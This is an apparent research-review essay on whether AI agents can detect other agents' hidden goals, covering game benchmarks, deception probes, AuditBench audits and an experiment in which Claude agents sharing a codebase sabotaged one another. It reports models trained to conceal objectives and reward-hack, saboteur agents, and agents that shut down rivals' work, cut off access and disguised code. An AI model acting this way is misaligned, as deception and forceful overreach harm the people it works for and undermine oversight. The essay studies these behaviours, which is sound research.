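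| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks (KataGo, December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on positions from known attacks (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against improving attackers | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training against improving attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

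The two attackers that faced the nine-round defender were different programs. The one that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, but it won only 4% when the defender took 4,096 steps.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program is unlikely to explore unfamiliar positions when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning. They reached this explanation partly by elimination, after finding the same weakness in a different type of network. KataGo is like a Bayesian observer whose list of possible opponents contains only itself. But KataGo also misjudged the ring, and a player that recognised the danger would have been safe without knowing anything about its opponent.

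These experiments concern the opponent's policy. KataGo correctly treated its opponent as trying to win, but had never learned to deal with this way of pursuing that goal. An observer that correctly identifies a target's goal could fail in the same way.

### What models expect of an AI opponent

Unlike KataGo, a language model can read a description of its opponent and adjust its play. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested whether 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this. In Kim's game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the other players choose at random, the average should be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads towards 0. A player's guess therefore suggests how much reasoning it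 expects from the others.

Kim told each model that it was playing against humans, other AI models or AI models "like you", and collected 50 guesses for each description. For 21 of the 28 models, the guesses were clearly lower against AIs. These models typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Twelve of the 21, including o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually guessed 0 against AIs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, usually guessed 50 whatever the description. The words "like you" lowered the average guess of the 21 models a little further, from 5.4 to 3.7.

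Kim interprets the difference as evidence of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models have learned to associate AI with careful calculation. The opponents existed only in the prompt, so the experiment could not show whether the models' expectations were accurate. If the 28 models had played one another and each had made its typical guess, the older models would have raised the winning number above 3, and a guess of 0 would have lost.

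This test measures the level of reasoning a model expects from its opponent, but not whether it can identify the opponent's goal. People seem to form expectations about both. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people playing a similar game chose 0 more often against language models than against other people. Most of those who did so said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, but some expected the models to be more cooperative. A target with a hidden goal could exploit that expectation of cooperation.

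### Predicting a move and responding to it

KataGo's network also has an output that predicts the opponent's next move. Training on this output helps the network learn faster, but the program doesn't use the prediction when choosing a move. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between prediction and action in language models. They use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict another agent's behaviour and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to respond to that behaviour rationally.

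The experiments measure prediction by the share of the other agent's moves that a model predicts correctly. They measure how well the model acts on its predictions by its average regret per round, compared with a player that always makes the best response.

In the simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Regret is how far a player's average score falls below the score for always winning, so it is 0 for a player that always wins and 1 on average for a player that chooses at random. Riemer and colleagues used a separate prompt to ask the model to predict the partner's move, so they could also calculate how well it would have done by acting on its prediction. They compared the models with a simple program that counts the partner's moves and learns from its own rewards.

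| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move its opponent made and still played about as badly as a player choosing at random. Random play is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, so an opponent can't exploit it, but it misses easy wins against one who always plays rock.

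One possible explanation is that the prediction wasn't available when the model chose its move. To test this, Riemer and colleagues put the prediction in the prompt. Mixtral's predictions were then 92% correct, but its regret was still 0.64. When they gave Llama 3 70B the partner's actual next move, its regret was 0.24, about three times that of the counting program. Telling it to maximise its reward reduced its regret to 0.15.

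The models may have had more trouble with long prompts than with modeling other agents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the partner's next move already available to Llama 3, removing the history of play reduced the model's regret from 0.77 to 0.21. But the same change raised its regret in rock, paper, scissors from 0.15 to 1.28. Riemer and colleagues conclude that the model had difficulty reasoning over long interactions.

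By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 Distill, a model trained to reason before answering, played almost perfectly but predicted only 64% of the partner's moves when asked. It played poorly, however, against a tit-for-tat partner in the prisoner's dilemma, where its regret was 4.79, compared with 0.25 for the counting program.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores don't describe current models. But they show that an agent can do well at either prediction or action while doing poorly at the other, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other. They also provide an example of the fourth cause of failure, in which an agent makes an inference but doesn't act on it.

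The test covers a partner's actions but not its beliefs or goals, since a partner that always plays rock needs neither. It also doesn't require a model to apply what it has learned about a partner to a new situation. *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), reports Oxford professor Geoff Bird's view that generalising a person's traits across contexts is the core of theory of mind. An observer looking for a hidden goal also needs to generalise its target's traits across contexts.

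### Giving hints to one listener and not another

Decrypto is a board game that rewards players for considering what others know. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts it for language models. Two teammates, an encoder and a decoder, share a numbered list of four secret words, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each round, the encoder receives a three-digit code and gives a public hint for each digit. For the code 2-3-4, the hints might be "bass" for jazz, "Zeus" for thunder and "takeoff" for plane.

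The decoder and an opponent, the interceptor, separately try to guess the code, and then everyone sees the answer. The interceptor never sees the secret words but can gradually work out what they are about from earlier hints. It wins if it guesses two codes or if the decoder gets two wrong. The encoder and decoder win if they last eight rounds. The encoder therefore needs hints that are clear to the decoder, which knows the words, but obscure to the interceptor.

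Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which human teams played against Llama 3.1 70B, then replayed the human encoders' hints with other decoders. The human decoders had won 40% of their games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the best model tested, won about 17%, and GPT-4o won about 3%. These percentages are rough because there were only ten games. The human encoders also couldn't adjust their hints to the new decoders, as teammates might in a live game.

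Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 did better as interceptors, holding the human teams to wins in 20% of games. The human teams also won 20% of games against a simple program that compares words using GloVe, a table of numbers based on which words tend to occur together.

A team of two such programs, one using GloVe and one using a similar table called Word2Vec, outperformed every team of language models in the comparison. But the programs coordinated well only while they kept to obvious associations, because they didn't share the less obvious ones. For example, the fiftieth closest word to "fire" in GloVe's table was "oil", which wasn't among the thousand closest in Word2Vec's. Neither program won a game as decoder for a human.

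#### Tests from child psychology

Lupu and colleagues also adapted two experiments from child psychology. In the first, a child sees a sweet box, finds that it contains pencils, and is asked what they had thought was inside or what another child would think before opening it. In the Decrypto version, the interceptor first guesses the secret words. The researchers then use two separate prompts to reveal the words and ask either what the interceptor had thought they were or what a second interceptor would think they were before seeing them. They count only rounds in which the first guess was wrong.

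Most models passed a weak version of the test, which required only an answer different from the true words. In the strong version, the answer had to match the model's original guess, and every model scored 10% or less. The later prompts did not include that guess, so the strong version was a demanding test of consistency. Models may therefore have scored low more because they could not reproduce their own reasoning than because they could not understand false beliefs.

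In the other experiment, the encoder had to predict the interceptor's guess. All the models tested except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that the interceptor would get the code right on nearly every turn, but it did so on only about 52% of turns. They made this prediction even in the first round, when the interceptor has no information and can only guess among 24 possible codes. Emphasising in the prompt that the interceptor didn't know the secret words made little difference.

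If the models had really expected the interceptor to succeed, they should have chosen different hints. Lupu and colleagues therefore think the models failed to reason from the interceptor's position and failed to use their predictions when choosing hints. Newer reasoning models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 did worse than the older Llama 3.1 on some of these tests, although Llama predicted the exact guess less accurately.

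The version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 compares the models' difficulties to those of children under five. That comparison applies to models from 2024 and early 2025. The tests cover only knowledge and beliefs, because every player knows from the rules of Decrypto what the others want.

### Following who knows what

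Newer models do much better at a related task. FANToM, a benchmark that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, contains conversations that people join and leave. A model reads the whole conversation and answers questions about who knows what. Under the strictest measure, it passes only if it correctly answers every such question about a piece of information. GPT-4 passed in about 12% of cases that year. In an informal rerun in 2026, GPT-5.5 passed in 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Humans scored 87.5% in the original study.

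The newer models were better at choosing between two descriptions of what someone believed than at listing everyone who knew a fact. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 answered as though a man had heard a story told before he joined the conversation. In another, GPT-5.5 wrongly left someone off a list because he had not explicitly confirmed what he had heard. People's scores varied much less between types of question, which suggests that they answered from a single consistent picture of the conversation.

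The comparison is approximate because the rerun used only 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets of questions, another language model graded the answers, and some questions were flawed. In one conversation, a speaker mistook one woman for another, and the official answer did not account for this. FANToM also tests only beliefs, and the model has no stake in the conversation. An agent that takes part has to keep track of what the others know and decide what to say.

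### Deciding what to share and what to ask

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents in this more active role. The benchmark has 160 workplace scenarios, each with three to five agents holding different private information. In one scenario, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent plan layoffs, and the human resources agent must help without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. Agents can speak to everyone or send direct messages, and their instructions specify what they may share and through which channel.

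A language model, GPT-5.2, scored the conversations on four measures: whether agents shared what they should, whether they asked the right agent for missing information, how quickly they learned what they needed, and how often they revealed secrets. YS and colleagues combined these scores into a total with a maximum of 1. They used a geometric mean, so a very poor result on one measure sharply lowers the total.

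GPT-5 had the best result, 0.62, using a method called ToM-Coach. Before each turn, a separate call to the same model produces a note about what each of the other agents knows and wants, and what it thinks of the agent about to speak. The agent reads the note before acting. A second method, ToM-Belief, keeps a record of such judgements and updates it after new messages.

| Model and method | Overall score | Rate of serious privacy violations |
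|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.15 | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o, ToM-Coach | 0.32 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o, ToM-Belief | 0.40 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 0.53 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5, privacy checklist | 0.59 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5, ToM-Coach | 0.62 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5, ToM-Belief | 0.60 | 7.6% |

The paper's abstract attributes GPT-4o's score of 0.40 to ToM-Coach, but its results table lists that score under ToM-Belief. Both methods improved the overall scores of all six models tested, which also included GPT-5-nano, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that the models had some ability to reason about others that they didn't use under an ordinary prompt. But both methods also gave the models extra calls to think, which may explain part of the gain. GPT-5 revealed the fewest secrets when it used a checklist that made it check its own messages but didn't ask it to model the other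 agents.

All the models were weakest at asking for information, scoring between 0.13 and 0.32, compared with 0.44 to 0.78 for sharing it. Agents usually learned what they needed in the first four rounds or not at all. YS and colleagues suggest that sharing is easier because each agent has a list of what it may share but has to work out for itself what to ask and whom. This weakness would also matter in the budget case, where the observer might learn a lot by asking who will be paid for the testing.

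The benchmark mainly concerns knowledge. The coach's notes include guesses about what other agents want, but no score measures whether those guesses are right. Each agent has its own objective, but they also share a task, and every agent in a conversation runs on the same model. The results therefore don't show how well an agent would recognise a colleague working towards a different goal.

### Decoding a partner's goal

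All these tests measure what an agent writes or does. Researchers can also search an agent's network activations for signs of another agent's goal. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a blog post about a small experiment, describes two agents on a 9-by-7 grid. Each had to pass through one of three corridors to reach its own goal, and both received a penalty if they collided. Agent A could see agent B move but never received B's goal.

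The experimenter trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to identify B's corridor from A's network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe scored 0.34 before the agents moved, about the same as random guessing, and 0.90 by the fifth step. Unlike most of the tests so far, this one concerns a goal, though an unusually simple one.

The result shows that A's activations contained information about where B was going, but not that A represented B's intention. After a few steps, B's position alone might reveal its corridor, and this type of network preserves the layout of the grid, so the probe may have detected only B's current position. One way to check would be to train the same kind of probe on B's position alone and compare the scores. The two agents also shared network weights, so some of what the probe found may have come from their shared training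 rather than from observing B.

To test whether A used the information, the experimenter added the pattern for B heading to a particular corridor to A's activations during an episode. This slightly changed A's next-move probabilities but not its longer-term behaviour. Only the pattern for the right-hand corridor had a bigger effect than a random change to the activations.

A may still have taken B's goal into account, because the pattern that best predicts B's corridor may not be the one A's network uses to choose actions, and the relevant information may be spread across many activations. If the change had made A avoid the corridor it indicated, that would have been much better evidence that A acted on a representation of B's goal.

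Like the programs that identified *StarCraft* strategies, the probe was trained on labelled examples, so it can only output left, centre or right. If B's real aim were to block A, the probe would still predict a corridor, and might even predict the correct one.

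## Experiments: can AI agents find a hidden goal in another agent?

In most of the experiments so far, the agents either knew what the others wanted or didn't need to know. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case by having language models play Werewolf, a game about finding hidden enemies, and secretly giving one player a goal that didn't match its role. The other players were already looking for enemies, but the rules gave them no reason to expect such a mismatch.

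### One player with a different goal

Two of the eight players are Werewolves. The other six are the Village team of four ordinary Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. Each night, the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day, the players debate for up to eight speaking turns and then vote, and anyone who receives more than half the votes leaves the game. The Village team wins if it removes both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once there are as many of them as surviving Village players.

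In the baseline games, every player's goal was for its own team to win. In the other games, one player kept its role and powers but had a different goal, either to survive regardless of which team won or to make its own team lose. Fauchard and colleagues ran 30 games for each combination of role, goal and model, using Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini.

The Village won about 71% of the baseline games. A self-preserving player on the Village team lowered this win rate by 13.75 percentage points on average and by 37 points at most. Of the twelve combinations of model and Village role, only one, a self-preserving Doctor played by Qwen, differed from the baseline by a statistically significant amount. Each combination had only 30 games, so chance could explain many of the individual falls. Sabotage made a statistically significant difference in all twelve combinations, and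 the largest fall, 57 points, came with a sabotaging Seer.

The win rates measure how much harm the changed goal did, but a team can lose even to a saboteur it correctly suspects. To find out whether the other players noticed anything, Fauchard and colleagues looked at what each player thought, said and did.

### Private reasoning and public talk

They first compared the players' private reasoning with their public statements. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar passages, and a clustering program sorted the passages into three groups without being given the players' goals. The groups for private reasoning closely matched the three goals. The main exception was the self-preserving Werewolf, which was hard to tell from an ordinary one because both need the Village to lose. Public statements by players with different goals largely overlapped,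 and how often a player spoke wasn't a consistent sign of its goal either.

The clear separation in private reasoning may be less informative than it looks. In the examples that Fauchard and colleagues publish, players often begin by restating their goal, so anyone with access to the reasoning could read the goal directly. The program may have grouped the passages partly by these restatements rather than by strategy.

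The public statements may still have contained clues despite their overlap. A clustering program groups passages by their largest differences, which might come from the stage of the game or from who has just died. Fauchard and colleagues found one clue by counting set phrases. Loyal Seers revealed their role in 36% of their statements, compared with 20% for self-preserving Seers and 22% for saboteurs. These counts are rough, and the clue is weak because a self-preserving Seer's statement is only 1.25 times as likely as a loyal Seer's to leave the role unrevealed. The other players also don't know who the Seer is, so they can't tell whose failure to reveal the role is a clue.

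Secret actions were more revealing. With Qwen, self-preserving Doctors protected themselves 38% of the time, compared with 6% for loyal Doctors. With Gemma, the rates were 70% and 15%. Saboteurs also voted very differently from loyal players. But the rules hide the Doctor's choice and the votes, so the others had to rely mostly on what players said.

### Asking the players directly

Fauchard and colleagues tested whether the players missed the changed goal because they never considered it. Twice a day, the researchers asked every player whether anyone was a "Rogue", meaning a player whose true objective differed from the usual one for its role. The prompt described both kinds of Rogue and explained that a Werewolf hiding its identity didn't count. Each player had to give a name or answer "None". For every model, role and goal, the loyal players answered "None" more than 90% of the time.

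The question mentioned a possible hidden goal, so failing to consider one can't fully explain the players' answers. Either the evidence wasn't enough to tell the goals apart, or the players reasoned badly about it.

The other players had little evidence of sabotage. The game keeps votes secret and never reveals the role of a removed player. If a sabotaging Seer falsely accuses a Villager and the Village votes the Villager out, nobody learns that the accusation was false. The number of votes against saboteurs hardly changed, so the other players don't seem to have mistaken them for Werewolves.

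The question also favoured the answer "None". Suppose a player thinks there is an even chance of a Rogue and has no idea which of the seven others it is. "None" then has a probability of 50% and each player about 7%. Naming someone becomes the better guess only if the evidence is more than seven times as likely if that player is the Rogue as it is if there is no Rogue. A player could therefore become much more suspicious of someone while "None" remained the best answer. Asking for the probability that each player was a Rogue would have revealed smaller changes in suspicion.

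It is also unclear how strongly an accusation suggested that a Rogue existed. That depends on the hit rate (how often players name the Rogue when there is one) and the false-alarm rate (how often they name someone when there is none). The reported figure implies a hit rate below 10%, and perhaps well below, since some accusations may have named the wrong player. If the figure also covers the baseline games, the false-alarm rate is below 10% too. With a hit rate of 8%, accusations would be rare, but they would still be strong evidence of a Rogue if the false-alarm rate were 0.5%, and no evidence at all if it were also 8%. The experiment includes games with and without a Rogue, so both rates could be calculated, but Fauchard and colleagues don't report them separately.

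Two further tests could help show whether the players lacked evidence or reasoned poorly from what they had. If players found the Rogue once votes and roles became public, they had probably lacked evidence. If a classifier trained on the public record of many games found Rogues that the players had missed, the players had probably overlooked something in that record. Until someone runs such tests, the result shows only that these models didn't find the hidden goal under these rules. They might have found it with better evidence.

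### A game with alibis to check

*Among Us* gives players more evidence to check. Crewmates move around a map completing tasks, while Impostors pretend to do the same and kill Crewmates when they can. Players see who is in the same room, so one player's alibi may contradict what another saw. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they know and vote on whom to eject.

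In 2025, Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso released a text version of the game to study deception by language models. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), they found that a model's internal activations can reveal deception. The other players can't detect deception this way because they don't have access to the model.

Detecting a lie is also different from detecting a hidden goal. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception and sabotage, uses statements from this version of the game and labels each statement's truth separately from the speaker's side. The set includes true statements by Impostors and false ones by Crewmates. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers instructed the models to produce the false Crewmate statements, which make up a quarter of the set. Without them, a detector could score well by recognising Impostors instead of lies.

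Even a good lie detector would miss the hidden goal of an *Among Us* Impostor that told the truth. *Lies We Can See* cites research suggesting that Impostors rely on equivocation more than on outright lies. *Telling FIBS* excludes statements that mislead without asserting anything false, so its *Among Us* data can't show whether a probe would catch them.

#### Is detection solved?

For a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) tested 21 models in 8,718 games of *Among Us*. Before and after each meeting's discussion, every player gave the probability that each other player was an Impostor.

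The thesis scores detection as 1 minus the average squared error of these probabilities, so a perfect player scores 1. When models played against copies of themselves, their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.86, and Mirakhor concludes that detection is solved. But a player can score nearly as well by guessing. If $k$ of the $m$ other living players are Impostors, a player that gives each of them the probability $k/m$ scores

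$$1 - \frac{k}{m}\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right).$$

The table compares the average scores with this kind of guessing.

| Players at the start | Crewmates' win rate | Detection score | Guessing, everyone alive | Guessing, one Crewmate dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Crewmates, 1 Impostor | 93.5% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 5 Crewmates, 1 Impostor | 92.3% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 4 Crewmates, 2 Impostors | 45.6% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
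| 5 Crewmates, 2 Impostors | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Crewmates did better than guessing against one Impostor, but hardly better against two. The comparison is approximate because the number of living players varies between meetings. Mirakhor describes the fall in detection scores as modest, but it looks serious compared with guessing because most of the Crewmates' advantage disappears. Mirakhor attributes the Impostors' success in pairs to covering for each other, but a pair also needs fewer kills to equal the number of Crewmates.

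The simulator also helped the Crewmates by checking players' claims about where they had been against its own log and marking some of those claims as lies in the listeners' prompts. This may partly explain why, for all 21 models, Crewmates were on average more suspicious of Impostors after a discussion than before it, by between half a percentage point and nearly 17 points. Discussion seems to have helped reveal Impostors in this setting, unlike in Fauchard and colleagues' Werewolf games.

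Mirakhor's players also knew from the rules that Impostors existed and what they wanted, so they only had to work out which players were Impostors.

### Keeping track of suspicions

Players might do better if they kept an explicit record of their suspicions. Mirakhor's agents kept one in structured notes that also recorded where they had been. Without the notes, their rate of false claims about their own movements rose from about 8% to about 60% or more. But the thesis doesn't test the suspicion record separately from the rest of the notes.

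*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested suspicion tracking more directly in a nine-player version of Werewolf with three Werewolves. A program separate from the language model estimated the probability that each player had each possible role. After an event such as a vote or an accusation, the program adjusted these estimates according to the type of event and how credible the speaker seemed. The researchers chose the weights by hand, so the program only approximated Bayes' rule. The language model received a summary of the leading suspects but still made the decisions.

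In 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, the summaries raised the good side's win rate against the Werewolves from 20.5% to 39.0%. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but better detection doesn't fully explain it. In separate sets of 150 games, the good side won 25.3% when only its own players saw the summaries and 31.3% when only the Werewolves did. If the summaries worked mainly by helping the good side find Werewolves, it should have won more often when only its own players saw them. Gao and colleagues don't settle on a cause. They also note that the comparison games used the same prompts with the belief information removed, so part of the difference may come from the prompt's structure.

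The estimates were only moderately accurate. When only the good side had them, the leading suspect was a Werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% for a random choice. The figure was 69% in the main games, but this includes estimates by the Werewolves, who already know their teammates.

Players' actions matched their leading suspect only 21% of the time in the main games. This is weak evidence that they inferred hidden roles but failed to act on them, because a Werewolf's leading suspect is usually a teammate, whom it has good reason to spare. The match rate rose to 37% when only the good side had the estimates. Prompting players more strongly to follow the estimates raised it from 25% to 28% but didn't improve the win rate. A good-side player's leading suspect was wrong about half the time, so ignoring it may often have been reasonable.

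The Witch, a good-side player, can poison someone, and how she uses this power is clearer evidence of better judgement. Without the summaries, Witches used poison in 29 of 200 games and hit their own side 22 times. With the summaries, they used it in 11 games and hit their own side 4 times. They hit 7 Werewolves in each set of games, so they made fewer mistakes without catching fewer enemies. But these numbers are small, and poison was too rare to explain the whole change in win rate.

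### Questioning a suspected saboteur

Players in these games can question one another only during short debates. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a longer form of questioning for groups of agents working together on tasks such as mathematics and coding. One agent has secret instructions to make the results worse or waste resources while appearing cooperative. The detector can see what the agents write but not their instructions.

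The detector, AgentXposed, begins with questionnaires based on HEXACO, a psychological model of personality traits. The questions become more probing, following the Reid technique, a structured method of interrogation. The system also monitors how the agents behave towards one another during the task, so it doesn't rely on their answers alone. Once it has identified a saboteur, it can try to guide the agent back to its proper role or remove it from the group.

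Xie and colleagues report high accuracy, and better results with HEXACO than with two other personality models. But all the agents in their groups are supposed to share one goal, so obstructing the work is enough to make an agent suspicious. Fauchard and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't hold where some conflict is legitimate. In the budget case, for example, the target might resist a proposal because it is bad for the target's company, and the observer would expect this. A detector would have to distinguish this open conflict of interest from a hidden one.

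### Investigators that examine a model

An investigator can learn more if its only job is to examine another model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that objective. They then asked four human teams to find the objective, and three did. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same model to AI investigators. An AI investigator can start again without remembering the answer, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like.

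Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this work to 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, which the researchers trained it not to admit. Some behaviours express goals, such as wanting users to become emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are closer to habits. The benchmark therefore measures how well an investigator finds hidden behaviours in general, not only hidden goals.

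The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) as it questions the target and studies the results. It then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeds if any are right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

| What the investigator can use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and results from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
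| Chat and a tool that alters activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and answers whose opening words a helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Chat and messages that the target wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Chat and the target's continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools make the target produce text that it wouldn't normally write as an assistant. For each tool, a helper model writes varied prompts and collects the answers. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for these tools, it succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than with chat alone.

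One planted behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback. The investigator rarely found this in ordinary chat, because it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. When the investigator used a tool that had the target write the user's messages, the target invented users who said they were from Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the target treated researchers from different companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the target was trained.

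#### Looking inside the target

Tools that let the investigator inspect or alter the target's activations helped less than the best text-only tools. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on targets with the stronger form of training against confession.

The investigator's tools made a large difference in a few cases. One target was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws, and the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, it succeeded in 8 attempts. With a tool that uses a separate model to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But two of the text-based tools raised the figure to 15, so the investigator didn't need access to the activations to find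 the behaviour.

The investigator also didn't fully use the evidence it had. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. For the target that grew more cheerful, summaries of earlier conversations described the change directly, but the investigator interpreted it as sycophancy. In both cases it didn't think of the right explanation, much like an observer that leaves the true goal off its list.

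When a tool altered a target's activations to encourage honesty, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating them. Interrogation might also produce false confessions, so a method such as AgentXposed needs to be tested on innocent agents as well as saboteurs.

*AuditBench* can't measure its investigator's false-alarm rate because every target has a planted behaviour. In practice, that rate would greatly affect how many of the investigator's reports are correct. Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden goal and an investigator finds it 58% of the time. If the investigator also reports a hidden goal in 20% of the models without one, only about 13% of its reports are correct. If it does so in 2% of them, about 60% are correct.

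#### What the extra access buys

The 58% success rate isn't directly comparable with the hit rate of less than 10% in Werewolf. The *AuditBench* investigator knows there is something to find, chooses its own questions and gets ten guesses. A Werewolf player gets one answer, can say there is nothing to find, and sees only what happens in the game.

Even through ordinary chat, the investigator has more control over the target than most agents would have over each other. It can write the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from whoever deploys a model, and it can start a new conversation at any time. In the budget case, the target's company controls those instructions, and the target may remember every question the observer has asked. An observer of similar ability to the investigator would probably do worse than 35.5% if it could only ask questions during the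 negotiation, though a more capable model might do better with the same access.

The target's training also affects the success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours by training on documents that described them and others by training on example conversations. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of targets and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest targets had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these targets, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

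Nobody knows which of these groups most resembles a model that acquires a hidden goal by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such a model may be harder to audit than any of theirs, because planting a single behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in a network.

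## Experiments: agents that misread one another's motives

Most of the experiments so far test whether an observer finds a hidden goal that exists. But an observer can also see hostility where there is none, as AI agents did with one another in an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026. Nobody had given any of the agents a hostile goal.

### Three agents and one codebase

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. The program ran on a machine that all three could reach, and at first none of them knew the others existed. The runs lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 for each model. The idea for the experiment came from behaviour the company had seen in real deployments.

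Each agent soon found that something was interfering with its work. Anthropic reports that every model it tested quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to protect their own code and sabotage the others' work, and the sabotage grew more aggressive as the others responded. Agents wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, cut off each other's access to the machine, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

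Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out by force, some when all but one agent gave up, and some when all three agreed to a truce. Others were never resolved. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the comparison, ended by force or stayed unresolved. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

That figure describes how the runs ended, and the agents may have behaved badly before that. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by forcibly locking the others out, then undid the lockout and made peace. Anthropic notes that these more capable models often locked out the others before resolving the conflict, and that greater skill lets an agent take forceful action sooner.

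#### What the agents could have inferred

The agents correctly saw that others were obstructing them, since the program could end up in only one language, but they misjudged the reason. A colleague with conflicting instructions is about as likely as a saboteur to overwrite a file, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and an overwritten file should hardly change an agent's suspicion of sabotage. An agent that concluded "sabotage" from an overwritten file alone must have either thought sabotage likely from the start or failed to consider conflicting instructions at all, which is the second cause of failure.

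The agents could probably have found better evidence of each other's motives in the code that had replaced their own. A saboteur has little reason to write a working TypeScript version of the program, so an agent that read one could have guessed that the other had been told to produce it.

Retaliation made the evidence harder to interpret. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to its colleague being a saboteur rather than an agent with different instructions, and believes a saboteur is ten times as likely to disguise its code. Finding disguised code then raises the probability of sabotage to about 0.71. But the colleague may have disguised the code only because the first agent kept deleting it. If an agent with different instructions is as likely as a saboteur to do this when attacked, the probability should stay at 0.2. An agent that ignores its own behaviour will mistake the response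 to its attacks for evidence of sabotage and conclude that the attacks were justified.

#### What changed when agents recognised the conflict

In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in notes the others could read, and asked a human to step in. Some apologised, and one Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

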